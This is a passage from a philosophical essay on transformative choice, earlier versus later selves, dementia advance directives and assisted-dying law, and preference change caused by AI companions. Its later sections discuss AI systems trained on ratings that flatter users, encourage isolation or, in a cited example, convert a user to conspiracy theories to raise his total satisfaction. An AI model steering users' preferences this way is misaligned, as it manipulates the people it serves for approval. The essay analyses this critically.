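Chang's view seems to let people give themselves a reason to do anything. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised this objection to a related view of Christine Korsgaard's, imagining a Mafioso who acquires a reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps just by deciding to. Chang replies that people can create reasons by willing them only when the reasons they already have don't settle the choice. The Mafioso has decisive reasons against shooting anyone, so his commitment gives him no reason to do it.

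If the options really are on a par, it is still not obvious what a person gains by committing herself rather than choosing arbitrarily, which Chang calls plumping. One answer is that commitment gives her a reason to keep to her choice. If Nora only plumps for the convent, the hospital is still on a par with it, and she would make no mistake by going back after a month. But if she commits herself and so creates a reason to stay by an act of will, she can perhaps undo it in the same way, and then it would be little help when she wants to leave.

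Paul would also ask how Nora can tell that the two lives are on a par when she has lived only one of them. Chang answers with the case of Mike May, who had an operation in 1999 that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. Even if he couldn't know beforehand what seeing would be like, he could know that it would make him less dependent on others in everyday tasks, and Chang thinks such facts are enough to estimate an option's value roughly. Nora likewise knows that the convent offers a shared purpose and rules out children, but she is less able to estimate the good that matters most to the sisters. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics mentions an argument against Pettigrew's method of assigning probabilities to values, which is that religious experiences may be impossible to understand in advance and infinitely good or bad.

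### Entering the convent

| | What could give Nora a reason to enter | Main difficulty in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Ullmann-Margalit | perhaps nothing decisive, though she can reasonably try the life in stages | each stage may change the standards by which she judges the next |
| Paul | a wish to discover who she would become | other new lives would also be discoveries |
| Callard | an imperfect grasp of what the sisters value, and a wish to grasp it better | others may have taught her to feel that something is missing |
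| Chang | her own commitment, if her other reasons leave the two lives on a par | she must be able to compare them first |

Catholic orders do much of what Ullmann-Margalit recommends. A woman usually lives with the community for a time, spends a year or more as a novice, and takes temporary vows for several years before she makes permanent ones. But the order also uses these years to form her, so by the time she makes permanent vows, she is judging the life as someone it has partly shaped.

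Suppose Nora's mother is ill and relies on her. On Chang's account, this may be a strong enough reason to stay that Nora doesn't need a commitment to decide. Paul's proposal doesn't take the mother's needs into account unless we add them as a separate consideration. On Callard's account, Nora can begin learning to pray while she looks after her mother, and she may not need to enter the convent.

Suppose Nora enters and leaves after six years, still finding prayer dull. On Paul's account her choice was a success, because she found out what the life was like. Callard's account fits better with how Nora would probably feel, that she had a reason to try but failed. If she stays and comes to love prayer, how that happened also matters. If she looked for what the sisters saw, and they answered her doubts honestly, her new love resembles Holt's attachment to childcare. If they punished her whenever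 she raised a doubt, it is closer to the adapted preferences of someone who has stopped looking for anything else.

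## Earlier selves against later selves

Suppose that before she entered the convent, Nora had asked a friend to fetch her if she ever began to care more about obedience than about nursing. When the friend arrives, Nora sends her away. The friend has to decide whether to follow Nora's earlier request or her present one.

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse even if he begs. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. She promises. In middle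 age, he is no longer a socialist and asks her to revoke the document.

### Whose word binds the wife?

Normally, a person who receives a promise can cancel it. If you promise to drive me to the airport and I find another lift, I can release you. Parfit thinks most people accept this for any promise, as long as the person cancelling it is of sound mind. A smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes can't release her by begging, but that is because addiction clouds his judgement. The husband is of sound mind, so if his wife still thinks he can't release her, Parfit argues, she must think that he is in some sense not the man to whom she made the promise.

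Parfit's account of personal identity explains how that could be. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival consists in bodily and psychological continuity, and what matters is the psychological part, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits. Because these connections can be strong or weak, we can divide a life into successive selves, as historians divide England's history into Anglo-Saxon and medieval periods. On the rival Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond these continuities, and it holds completely or not at all. A wife who accepts the Complex View can compare her promise to one made to a dying friend to help his children, from which nobody can release her after he dies. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes this attitude more plausible, not that it entails it.

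Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit applies his theory only where it helps the young man. Parfit thinks people can bind only their present selves by a promise, so if the older husband is a different enough self that he can't release his wife, it is hard to see how the younger one could sign away the older one's inheritance. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be the self who promised. Beck adds that marriage vows usually end when a spouse dies, so she may be the young man's widow, but the document requires a wife's consent. If both have changed only partly, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some power to cancel it, and Beck thinks it is unclear how these balance.

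The wife could reach her conclusion without any theory of selves. Her husband wanted the promise to guard against exactly this request, and she might deny that people can always cancel promises made to them for that purpose. But our sympathy for the young man may depend a good deal on his cause. A different young landowner might fear that he will grow soft, and make his wife promise never to let him give anything to the peasants. If he wants to be generous at fifty, few people would think that she has to stop him, although she made the same sort of promise in the same circumstances.

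### Margo

The middle-aged Russian can still argue with his wife. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses people who have lost that ability, including Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to change at random, and she kept painting much the same picture. A medical student who visited her thought her one of the happiest people he had known.

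Dworkin asks us to suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document saying that if she developed Alzheimer's, she should not be treated for any other life-threatening illness. She now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

The usual legal answer is to follow the advance directive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the standard order, in which doctors and relatives should follow a patient's instructions if there are any, otherwise try to work out what she would have chosen, and consider her general best interests only if they can't do that. This order suits a permanently unconscious patient, who has no present wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones. It suits Margo less well, because she has dementia but enjoys her days, and her present wishes may conflict with her earlier ones.

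Dworkin thinks that both respect for her autonomy and concern for her welfare still favour the document. On his view, we let people make choices that are bad for them because autonomy allows them to shape their lives by their own character and convictions. Margo did this when she signed, and she has made no later decision of the same kind, so the earlier one stands. This is precedent autonomy, on which a person's earlier, competent decisions govern how others should treat her later. If Margo were still competent, a new decision would replace the old one. Her earlier decision governs only once she has lost the capacity to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self", which takes more than finding medical decisions too complicated.

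His argument about welfare depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. A woman who loved dolls at six gains nothing from a doll at sixty if she no longer enjoys them. Critical interests are in having the things one values come about, whether or not one experiences them. A sailor who cares about his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and Dworkin thinks it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after his death. He generally ranks critical interests higher. Margo's enjoyment of her painting is experiential, while her wish not to end her life in a state she found degrading is critical, so treating her pneumonia would give her more afternoons of enjoyment but sacrifice something more important to her.

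### Dresser and the present patient

The law professor Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that decisions about a patient can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that Margo's earlier wishes went unfulfilled, but nobody can now do anything for the woman who had them.

Dworkin's defenders can reply that if we can still serve the dead sailor's interest in his boat, fulfilling a wish is not pointless just because the wish is past. Dworkin goes further and holds that the interests Margo defined for herself while competent are still her most important ones, even though she can no longer take an interest in them.

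Dresser's other doubt, which she raised in reply to Dworkin, is whether the earlier person understood dementia well enough when refusing treatment. A surgeon has to explain an operation before a patient's consent counts, but people can refuse future treatment in a document without anyone checking that they know what dementia is like. It is also hard for them to know, because healthy people are bad at imagining life with a disability and nobody can experience dementia before deciding.

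How much Margo's happiness matters depends on why she signed the document. If she expected to be frightened and miserable, her happiness shows that she was wrong, and following the document would be like giving someone poison that he mistook for water. But she may have accepted that she might be happy and still not wanted to live without her judgement or have her children remember her that way. Her happiness does not count against these reasons, because they were not predictions about how she would feel.

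### Jaworska and the ability to value

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that some loss of capacity could give the earlier self authority, but she thinks Dworkin puts the threshold in the wrong place. His idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world, and dementia often damages the ability to act long before the ability to hold values. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care about her family and believe in helping others, even though her memory is too poor for her to work out how to act on those values.

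Suppose this woman once valued independence above everything and so refused treatment in advance. She no longer cares about independence but does care about seeing her daughter. On Dworkin's view, the refusal should be followed because she can't run her own life. Jaworska holds that her love for her daughter is a value and not just a source of pleasure, so it has authority over how she is treated by others, who can do the planning for her.

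A defender of Dworkin can reply that the woman has kept some of her old values but lost those that would have competed with her wish to go on living. That is true, but many competent people lose values with age, as the Russian did, and we don't let their younger selves decide for them. Jaworska's argument offers less help to a patient with no values left. If Margo enjoys her sandwiches and paints but no longer values anything, Jaworska's threshold leaves her in the same position as Dworkin's does.

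Seana Shiffrin lowers the threshold further. She thinks an important part of autonomy is controlling one's experience by making choices, which a patient can do as long as she has preferences and a will. Defenders of Dworkin's view can agree that this control deserves protection and still insist that acting on one's convictions matters far more.

### Is Margo someone else?

Parfit's Complex View suggests a more radical reply. If Margo has too few psychological connections with the woman who signed the document, they may be different people, and nobody has the right to refuse antibiotics on a stranger's behalf. Dresser also used this argument.

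Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock reply that the earlier woman's authority depends on whether the patient is still a person, meaning a being with capacities such as rationality. If she is, the earlier woman has no right to control her. If she isn't, they think the earlier woman has "something like a property right" over her successor, as people have a say over their corpses. But a corpse feels nothing, so extending that right to someone who enjoys the garden would take a further argument.

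David DeGrazia holds that we can lose the capacities of a person and still exist, because we may be conscious minds of a simpler kind. Ordinary attitudes support him to some extent. People who dread dementia think of it as something that will happen to them, and a wife who visits her husband in a care home usually thinks he is the same man.

Jeff McMahan grants that Margo is the same individual as the woman who signed the directive, but thinks a person's rational concern for their own future should weaken as their psychological connections to it do. He still sides with the earlier woman, because she was rational and her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* objects that this is inconsistent, because if Margo is only weakly connected to the woman who signed, the directive should have correspondingly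 weak authority over her.

This objection is convincing and resembles Beck's complaint about the Russian. Parfit's theory helps the wife explain why her husband can't release her, but it also makes the older man nearly a stranger to the young one who gave away his land. If weak connections count at all, they seem to favor the present self.

### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's story, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to bind him tighter if he begged for release. A Ulysses contract in psychiatry is similar. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that if she becomes manic she wants her doctors to admit and treat her, even if she refuses at the time.

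These contracts look easier to accept than Margo's document. The woman may have had several episodes, so she knows what she is refusing to go through again. The episode will probably end, and she can then say whether the doctors did right and change the contract if they didn't. Nobody can ever ask Margo whether she is glad that her doctors withheld the antibiotics. The woman's later approval is also better evidence than the gladness of Harman's young mother, because it rests on values she held before the episode, while the mother's love for her child came from the choice itself.

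Ulysses contracts also raise a problem of timing. They are most useful early in an episode, before the woman has emptied her bank account, but at that stage she may still be competent. If the doctors wait until she is clearly incompetent, the law may allow them to treat her anyway, so the contract adds little. If they act sooner, they override someone who understands the proposed treatment and refuses it. She would then be in the same position as the Russian, except that the doctors can expect her earlier outlook to return. That expectation is a substantial reason to hold her to the contract for two weeks, but a poor reason to hold her to it for a year.

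### The law on advance requests

Refusing antibiotics is different from asking a doctor to end one's life, and the legal disputes have mostly been about the second.

In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's who had asked for euthanasia in writing. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. Her written request was unclear because it partly left the timing to her own judgement. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient who can no longer express her will, if the case meets the law's other conditions, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.

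Spain also allows people who have lost capacity to receive an assisted death based on earlier written instructions. Of the 1,219 procedures that ended there in 2025, 71 began with such instructions, according to Europa Press' *Un total de 574 personas recibieron la prestación de ayuda para morir* (2026). The total includes procedures that ended because officials refused the request or the patient died first.

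Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical aid in dying since 30 October 2024, under rules explained in the Government of Quebec's *Advance request for medical aid in dying*. A person can make a request only after being diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that leads to incapacity, and must describe the symptoms at which they would want to die. When those symptoms recur, the patient can receive aid in dying only if a doctor or specialised nurse judges that they are suffering unbearably and that the suffering cannot be tolerably relieved, and a second professional agrees. Only a person who still has capacity can formally withdraw a request, but if a patient without capacity refuses the procedure and the doctor therefore does not go ahead, the refusal cancels the request.

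Québec's position is legally awkward because criminal law is federal. Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) stated in June that ending a life on an advance request was still an offence everywhere in Canada. Québec's prosecutors have issued directives meant to reassure clinicians, but AQDMD, a Québec group that campaigns for assisted dying, reports that some still hesitated for fear of prosecution (*Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir*, 2026). People had registered 3,463 requests by 4 October 2026 (CityNews, *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID*, 2026). The province had not yet published how many had led to a death.

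A federal bill would remove the conflict by permitting assisted death on an advance request, but only in provinces that have passed their own laws on the matter (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-41*, 2026). Alberta has barred the practice. The bill is not yet law, and The Canadian Press reported on 19 November that the House of Commons had voted 225 to 89 to send it to committee (*Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases*, 2026).

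Margo would not qualify under the bill. Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access* quotes the justice minister, Sean Fraser, as saying that patients who remain content with their lives could not get assisted death, even if they met the conditions they had written down. So these rules require both the earlier self's request and the later self's suffering.

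It remains unclear what counts as suffering. Laurent Boisvert, a doctor who provides assisted deaths in Québec, told CityNews that a patient's request reflects her true wishes even if she seems happy after dementia has taken away what she valued. He called that loss the real suffering. In Dworkin's terms, he counts damage to critical interests as suffering. Samir Sinha, a geriatrician, sees no difficulty when a patient is plainly unhappy but is nervous about less clear cases. Two clinicians applying the same rules to the same contented patient could disagree if one judged suffering by how she feels and the other by what she has lost.

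### Which self should prevail?

| | The Russian | The manic patient | Margo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the later self competent? | yes | sometimes | no |
| Did the earlier self know what the later state was like? | only from watching others | yes, after earlier episodes | only from watching others |
| Will the earlier outlook return? | probably not | probably | no |
| What caused the change? | age, and perhaps wealth | an episode of illness | brain disease |

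The Russian's later self is competent, which supports following his later wishes, and most people would accept this if his earlier ideals were less attractive. Even when the later self isn't competent, the earlier self shouldn't necessarily decide everything. Margo can't make a binding decision about antibiotics, but if she pulls her arm away from a needle, her doctors have a reason to stop, much as an uncle should stop tickling a boy who asks him to.

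An earlier self's claim may be weaker when the change in preferences is permanent. The doctors treating the manic patient are acting for someone who will recover and have to live with what she does now. Margo won't recover, so nobody with her old values will ever suffer from the doctors' decision to treat her. But that doesn't settle the matter if, as Dworkin holds, critical interests can outlast the ability to care about them.

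The cause of the change affects whether the later outlook improves on the earlier one. If the Russian studied farming and concluded that small plots would leave the peasants hungry, he has learned something, and his wife should listen. If his socialism faded as the inheritance came closer, she has reason to be suspicious. Dementia destroyed the abilities Margo would have needed to reconsider her view of it, so her contentment does not count against her earlier opinion. The contentment can still be good for her, since people can benefit from a pleasure without reasoning their way to it.

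Jaworska also considers how much each self stands to lose, which none of the rows covers. In unpublished work that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, she considers an earlier self who preferred to die only to avoid complicating relations with relatives she cared little about. It would be strange to let that preference outweigh a contented patient's interest in staying alive. Jaworska thinks the patient's survival should also prevail over the more serious wish to keep one's life story intact, because a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well.

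This is persuasive for many people, but perhaps not for all. A scholar who has given up a family and much else for the sake of her intellect may reasonably think that the damage would be greater in her case. Her doctors can hardly judge this from a signature on a standard form, though it would help if the form had asked whether she would still refuse treatment if she turned out to be happy.

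## Applying the tests to preferences an AI has helped produce

When a person's preferences change through conversations with an AI system, the company that runs the system may profit and may also cite the new preferences as proof that its product is good, whereas nobody profited from the change in Margo's preferences.

Suppose Joan, who is 44, moves to a new city for work. In her first week she installs an AI companion, a chatbot designed for continuing personal conversation, and tells it that she wants more friends. She talks to it every evening for a year. Her colleagues invite her to a pub quiz on Thursdays, and she went a few times in the spring, but now she stays in with the companion. She says she prefers the companion to friends and is glad she found it. The company trains the companion partly on users' ratings, so replies like those rated highly become more common.

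### How real the influence is

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. But persuading someone on one point doesn't show that their values have changed.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for patterns that could disempower users. They found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate was substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations Claude passed definitive moral judgements on people the user knew, and in others it wrote entire personal messages about sensitive matters, which users seem to have sent word for word.

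Joan has had 365 conversations. If the rate were exactly one in a thousand and the evenings were independent, the chance of at least one such conversation in a year would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent. Such conversations probably cluster among fewer people than this calculation assumes. The study measured the potential for harm in a general assistant, not actual harm from a companion, so it makes Joan's case plausible without showing how common it is.

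### What the tests return

Joan does not have sour grapes in Elster's sense, because she gained an option rather than losing one as the fox did. She can still go to the quiz and she knows it, so a lack of alternatives can't explain why she stays in. This assumes that she could have made friends. If she had spent months trying and failing, her low opinion of friendship might be a consolation that the companion makes easier to keep. Her options may also shrink later, since colleagues eventually stop inviting someone who never comes. Her preference would then have narrowed her options, the reverse of what happened to the fox.

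A person fails Elster's other test if her strict preferences reverse. A year ago Joan would have ranked an evening with a chatbot well below an evening with friends, and now she ranks it above, so she fails. But she had never tried it, and Elster gives preferences based on learning more weight than untested ones. To find out whether she has learned something, the company could switch the chatbot off for a few months. If she went back to preferring her friends, her preference had depended on having the chatbot available. If she still preferred the chatbot, she might have learned what suits her, or she might be missing the chatbot as a smoker misses cigarettes.

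Colburn objects only to covert influence, and Joan can see much of what draws her to the companion. It is patient, keeps a record of her sister's name, and is available at eleven at night. But its replies may also be a little warmer when she mentions staying in, because users in training rated such replies highly. If learning this would make Joan lose her taste for the companion, the influence is covert. Someone has to know about the influence to tell her, though. The people who put ice cream frames into a film know what they did, whereas the company may know only that it trained on ratings, not which habits the training produced or how they affected Joan. Telling her only that the company trains on ratings would probably not change her preference.

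Several other tests are quicker to apply:

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | allows | she is satisfied, with no desire that conflicts |
| Historical (Mele) | probably allows | conversation engaged her judgement, and she could probably give up the companion |
| Historical (Christman, 1991) | probably excludes | in her first week she would have resisted losing interest in friends |
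| Historical (Christman, revised) | unclear | she would have to learn how the change happened before she could say whether it alienates her |
| Content (Stoljar, 2000) | allows | she is not acting on an oppressive norm |
| Flourishing (Khader) | depends on her life | she may still have enough human company at work and with her sister |

Khader's test matters most if Joan gives up people altogether. Affiliation is on Nussbaum's list, and few people think that anyone flourishes entirely without it. But Barnes would ask for independent evidence that Joan is worse off before discounting her contentment, and our own dislike of living that way, however common, would not count as such evidence.

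That leaves any instructions from the earlier Joan. Suppose she told the companion in the first week to urge her to go out if she ever started cancelling plans to talk to it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. In one version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her, and she ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

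Joan is competent, so she can presumably cancel her instruction, as the middle-aged Russian would like to cancel his. But the Russian's wife had not talked him out of socialism, so if the companion's replies helped change Joan's mind, the company is in a worse position than the wife. It can't treat Joan's change of mind as releasing it from the instruction, just as the dean can't defend himself by pointing out that Beth now loves her work.

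### What is new about the case

When Joan wonders whether she is becoming a recluse, she may well ask the companion. Her approval of her new life then comes partly from the same conversations that produced it. The obedient wife had a similar problem, but she could sometimes think things over without her husband.

Ratings may make this worse. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Suppose that when someone mentions a night out, the companion can either encourage them to go, which 70 users in 100 rate highly, or tell them that a quiet evening sounds lovely, which 80 rate highly. Training on those ratings makes the second reply more common, even though nobody at the company wanted to keep anyone at home. Elster doubted that rulers could often deliberately produce convenient wants in their subjects. Here nobody needs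 to intend the effect or know how to produce it, because training selects the replies that get high ratings. A test that excludes only deliberate manipulation would therefore miss this effect.

Carroll and colleagues show how the same thing can happen over time. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates his first exposure to them at −100. The exposure converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. After three exposures his total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that maximises his total satisfaction, as he rates it at each moment, will convert him whenever it expects to deal with him for more than two rounds. This is a slow, ordinary version of Zinke's preference adjustment machine. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) draws the implication for economists that people's choices are not always independent evidence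 of their welfare if a system can satisfy wants it helped create.

The other novelty is scale, since a possessive friend can keep one or two people at home, but a companion with millions of users can shift them all in the same direction. Suppose the quiz needs teams of four, and two of Joan's colleagues also start spending Thursdays with a companion. The remaining two no longer have a team. They have lost an option because other people's preferences changed, and if they then decide that quizzes are childish, that is a classic case of sour grapes. So a product can give each of its users more options and still take options away from people who don't use it.

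### Parents, teachers and friends

A critic can object that other people have always shaped our preferences. Joan's parents taught her to be polite, a teacher got her interested in history, and a friend at university talked her out of studying law. She controlled hardly any of these influences, and some of the people behind them benefited. If that doesn't discredit her politeness or her love of history, it seems arbitrary to discount her new preference because software helped produce it. We can call this the parity argument.

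The argument is strong because nobody controls the whole history of their preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that institutions often shape preferences on purpose, for instance through moral education or efforts to stop people smoking. And if Joan had spent the year with a new boyfriend and lost interest in the quiz, few people would have said that the preference wasn't hers.

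One answer is that AI systems have advantages no boyfriend has. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that an AI system can generate many replies and choose the most persuasive. It doesn't get tired, doesn't have a reputation to worry about in the way a person does, and can adjust its messages based on its conversations with everybody else. These advantages are reasons to expect strong influence but don't measure it, though they fit the finding that AI systems out-persuade experts. But strong influence isn't a fault in itself. A gifted teacher changes her pupils far more than a dull one does, and we don't trust their love of history less for that.

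A better answer is that human influence is kept in check. The boyfriend has moods, a job and friends of his own, and Joan's sister will tell her if she thinks he is bad for her. The companion is more like a paid visitor whose agency keeps her on only if clients rate her highly and retrains her every month to say more of what they liked. She might be sincerely kind, but we would hesitate to treat a client's preference for her over his friends as good evidence that she was better for him.

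The parity argument shows that software's involvement is not a defect in itself, and that we should apply the same test to Joan, the boyfriend and the visitor. It gives no reason to expect the same result for all three.

### Proposals from AI research

Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, have proposed several ways to treat preferences like Joan's.

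Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, hold that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as second-order preferences about which ones to have. Joan might be happy for a good argument to change her mind but object to being swayed by flattery. Relying on Colburn, they treat manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable and learning and character planning as acceptable. This improves on simple approval, because Joan can like her new preference and still object to how it formed. But her attitude to how it formed may have changed too. Asking her in the first week would avoid that problem, although few people have a considered view about an influence they have never experienced. Franklin and colleagues also say that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one, which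 is sensible, but they do not explain how to weigh the two.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes of value and argues that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. People tend to forget the danger of preventing legitimate changes. Joan may have found out that she is a solitary person who only wanted friends because everyone else had them, and a companion that kept pressing her about the quiz would then be holding her to a mistake. Ammann suggests judging a change by how far the person determined it herself, but presents this as a preliminary account and admits that self-determination alone does not settle everything. Joan's case is mixed by this standard. She opened the app every evening of her own accord, but she never decided to lose interest in friends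 and instead, in Ullmann-Margalit's terms, drifted into it.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are not the basic standard, because people construct them from values and reasons. A system that aims only at preferences therefore aims at the wrong thing. This suggests asking Joan what she wanted friends for. If she wanted someone to talk to about her day, the companion may provide much of that, but if she wanted people who would need her help in return, it provides none of it, however pleased she is. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports a related proposal that systems should work with values that have some justification, because values without one may have come from manipulation, addiction or unequal power.

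Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that better information won't settle every case, since a person's informed preferences can change too. They propose that a general AI assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't assume they know for certain what a person wants, leaves hard choices to them, and lets their values grow without manipulating or restricting them. This advice is useful for Joan's companion but incomplete, and they say that society will have to decide collectively what the ideal contains. A companion also has a different role from an assistant, because a good friend usually cares whether you have friends, which a good secretary need not do.

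Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop, and they sketch five limits on a system that serves someone over a long period:

- Coherence: it should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and their longer-term goals and values.
- Endorsement: looking back at the end, the person should not wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
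- Bounded influence: it should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with how those preferences would otherwise have developed.
- Accuracy: it should not worsen the factual errors on which their preferences depend.
- Open options: the less certain it is about what they want, the more it should preserve their ability to choose later.

Joan's companion easily meets the endorsement limit, because she judges the change as the person she has become. It could meet the coherence limit by eroding her wish for friends until nothing conflicted with staying in. The limit on influence requires a comparison, and nobody knows whether Joan would otherwise have joined the quiz team or spent the year alone. Kanwal and Tran say the right comparison depends on the context, and for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They also admit that comparing with no intervention isn't enough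 where people's preferences already reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. The sizes of the permitted shifts are still undecided.

The last two limits are more helpful because they don't depend on Joan's present opinion of her life. If she wrongly believes her colleagues invite her out of pity, the companion should not agree. While it is unclear what she would want on reflection, the companion should make it easy for her to keep her place in the team, perhaps by reminding her to answer the invitations.

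Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. They found that every rule either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often permits only inaction. They conclude that designers must balance adding only value that is beyond dispute, which may mean doing very little, against making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

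### Three verdicts

Joan is a competent adult, and nobody may delete the companion without her knowledge, so her preference is protected on any sensible view. The disputed questions are how far it shows what is good for her and whether the company may rely on it.

If Joan's current preference counts fully, the system should act on it. When she asks for help declining the quiz, it should write a friendly message. This respects her and avoids the arrogance of telling a contented woman that she is wrong about how to spend her evenings. But it also lets the company justify each change by pointing to the preference that the change produced. As with the wife who no longer minds the dishes, the justification looks better the more completely the influence succeeds.

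If Joan's preference counts less, the system should discount it. Suppose she rates an evening with the companion at 8 and the quiz at 5. If the system halves the companion's rating to 4, it should urge her to go out. If it counts the rating at 70 per cent, which makes it 5.6, it should leave her alone. The answer changes at 62.5 per cent, and I can't see a principled way of choosing the percentage. AI systems already help to choose the music people hear and the news they read, so discounting every preference that AI has helped to shape would also soon affect a large share of what anybody wants. It would be particularly unfair to a housebound man for whom the companion is the best company available in the evenings.

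The remaining verdict is that her preference counts as evidence of her good only if it survives a stated check. For example, someone could tell Joan what the company trained the companion to do and what the company knows about the effects. She would then spend two months without the companion, while her colleagues' invitations are still open. Finally, someone with no stake in the answer would ask her, outside the app, what she wants. Each step comes from one of the tests: the disclosure from Colburn's, the break from Elster's, and the independent questioner from the need to make it less likely that her approval only echoes the companion's replies.

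The company can also do an experiment that no parent could, because it runs one system for many people. It could take new users who say they want friends and randomly assign them to two versions, one of which encourages them to go out. Suppose that after a year 60 per cent of users of the ordinary version prefer the companion to friends, but only 20 per cent of users of the encouraging version do. The preference then depends heavily on a setting the company chose, and Joan's gladness is weak evidence that she is better off. If the figures were 60 and 55, the setting would explain little, and the companion's merits might explain more. The experiment would be much better evidence than a million ratings from satisfied users, though it wouldn't show whether Joan's own preference depends on the setting.

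I think this verdict is the best of the three, mainly because it requires the company, which caused the change and wants to rely on it, to show that the preference would survive. Joan's sister had no part in the change, so she can take Joan at her word when Joan says she would rather not have visitors on Thursday. The check can still be wrong in both directions. Two months may be too short to make a friend, and a preference that has become second nature may survive any check we can devise, as the warehouse worker's contempt for ambition probably would.

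Under this verdict, a system that serves Joan should do what she asks from day to day, including declining the quiz for her. It should not treat her contentment as a success to train on until her preference has survived a check. If she once asked it to push her to go out, it should remind her of that, ask whether she still wants it to, and accept her answer without asking again every week. If she doesn't want to take part in a check, nobody should make her, but the company would have to go on serving her without advertising her as someone whose life it had improved.

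## AI advice on life-changing choices

Nobody asked Joan's companion to change what she wanted, but people do ask AI systems what they should do with their lives. Suppose Nora, the nurse who is thinking of entering a convent, asks an assistant whether she should. The assistant has access to ten years of her emails and diary entries, and to records of many thousands of other lives.

### The value that data cannot supply

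Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that an AI system can't make a life-changing choice rational if the choice wasn't rational already. He assumes that the system has no biases and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, so his argument doesn't depend on the faults of current models.

AI can help Nora identify her options and their possible outcomes, and estimate how likely each outcome is. For instance, it could find an order that lets nurses go on working, or work out how many novices leave. Estimating how much she would value each outcome is harder, since on Paul's account Nora can learn what a wholly new kind of life is worth to her only by living it. Villiger considers several ways a system might supply that value and rejects them all.

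An AI adviser could learn from the values that other people report. Courts use systems that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and these can learn from a clear record of whether past prisoners did, but there is no such record of value. As with Aneri's two selves, a nun's rating of 90 can't be compared with Nora's ratings until something links their scales. Two shared points would be enough. Suppose the nun gives 20 to a day of flu and 60 to a day by the sea, while Nora gives them 0 and 10. The nun's 90 is 70 above flu, or 1.75 times the gap between flu and the seaside, so it becomes 17.5 on Nora's scale. But this works only if flu and the seaside are worth the same to both women, and Villiger thinks that such anchors don't seem to exist. Verbal ratings such as "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but two people may mean different things by them.

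The women who entered convents didn't know beforehand what the life would be worth to them, so their choices don't show which option was better. This limits an AI adviser that infers preferences from choices, as a streaming service does with films.

Or the system could use Nora's own records. In Villiger's example, a person watches a lot of baby videos. To forecast from this how much she will value parenthood, the system needs a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more, and this comes from data about other people. Nora may usually have enjoyed the things she wrote about warmly, and the system could generalise from that instead. But Villiger sees no reason why her warm words about a life she has never lived should indicate its value. So the system relies either on how much other people value the new life or on how much Nora values other things.

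### Forecasts from similar people

A critic can answer that many useful forecasts rely on evidence about other people, as when a surgeon tells a patient that an operation succeeds nine times in ten. Dougherty and colleagues use their Mystery Closet example to make the same point about value.
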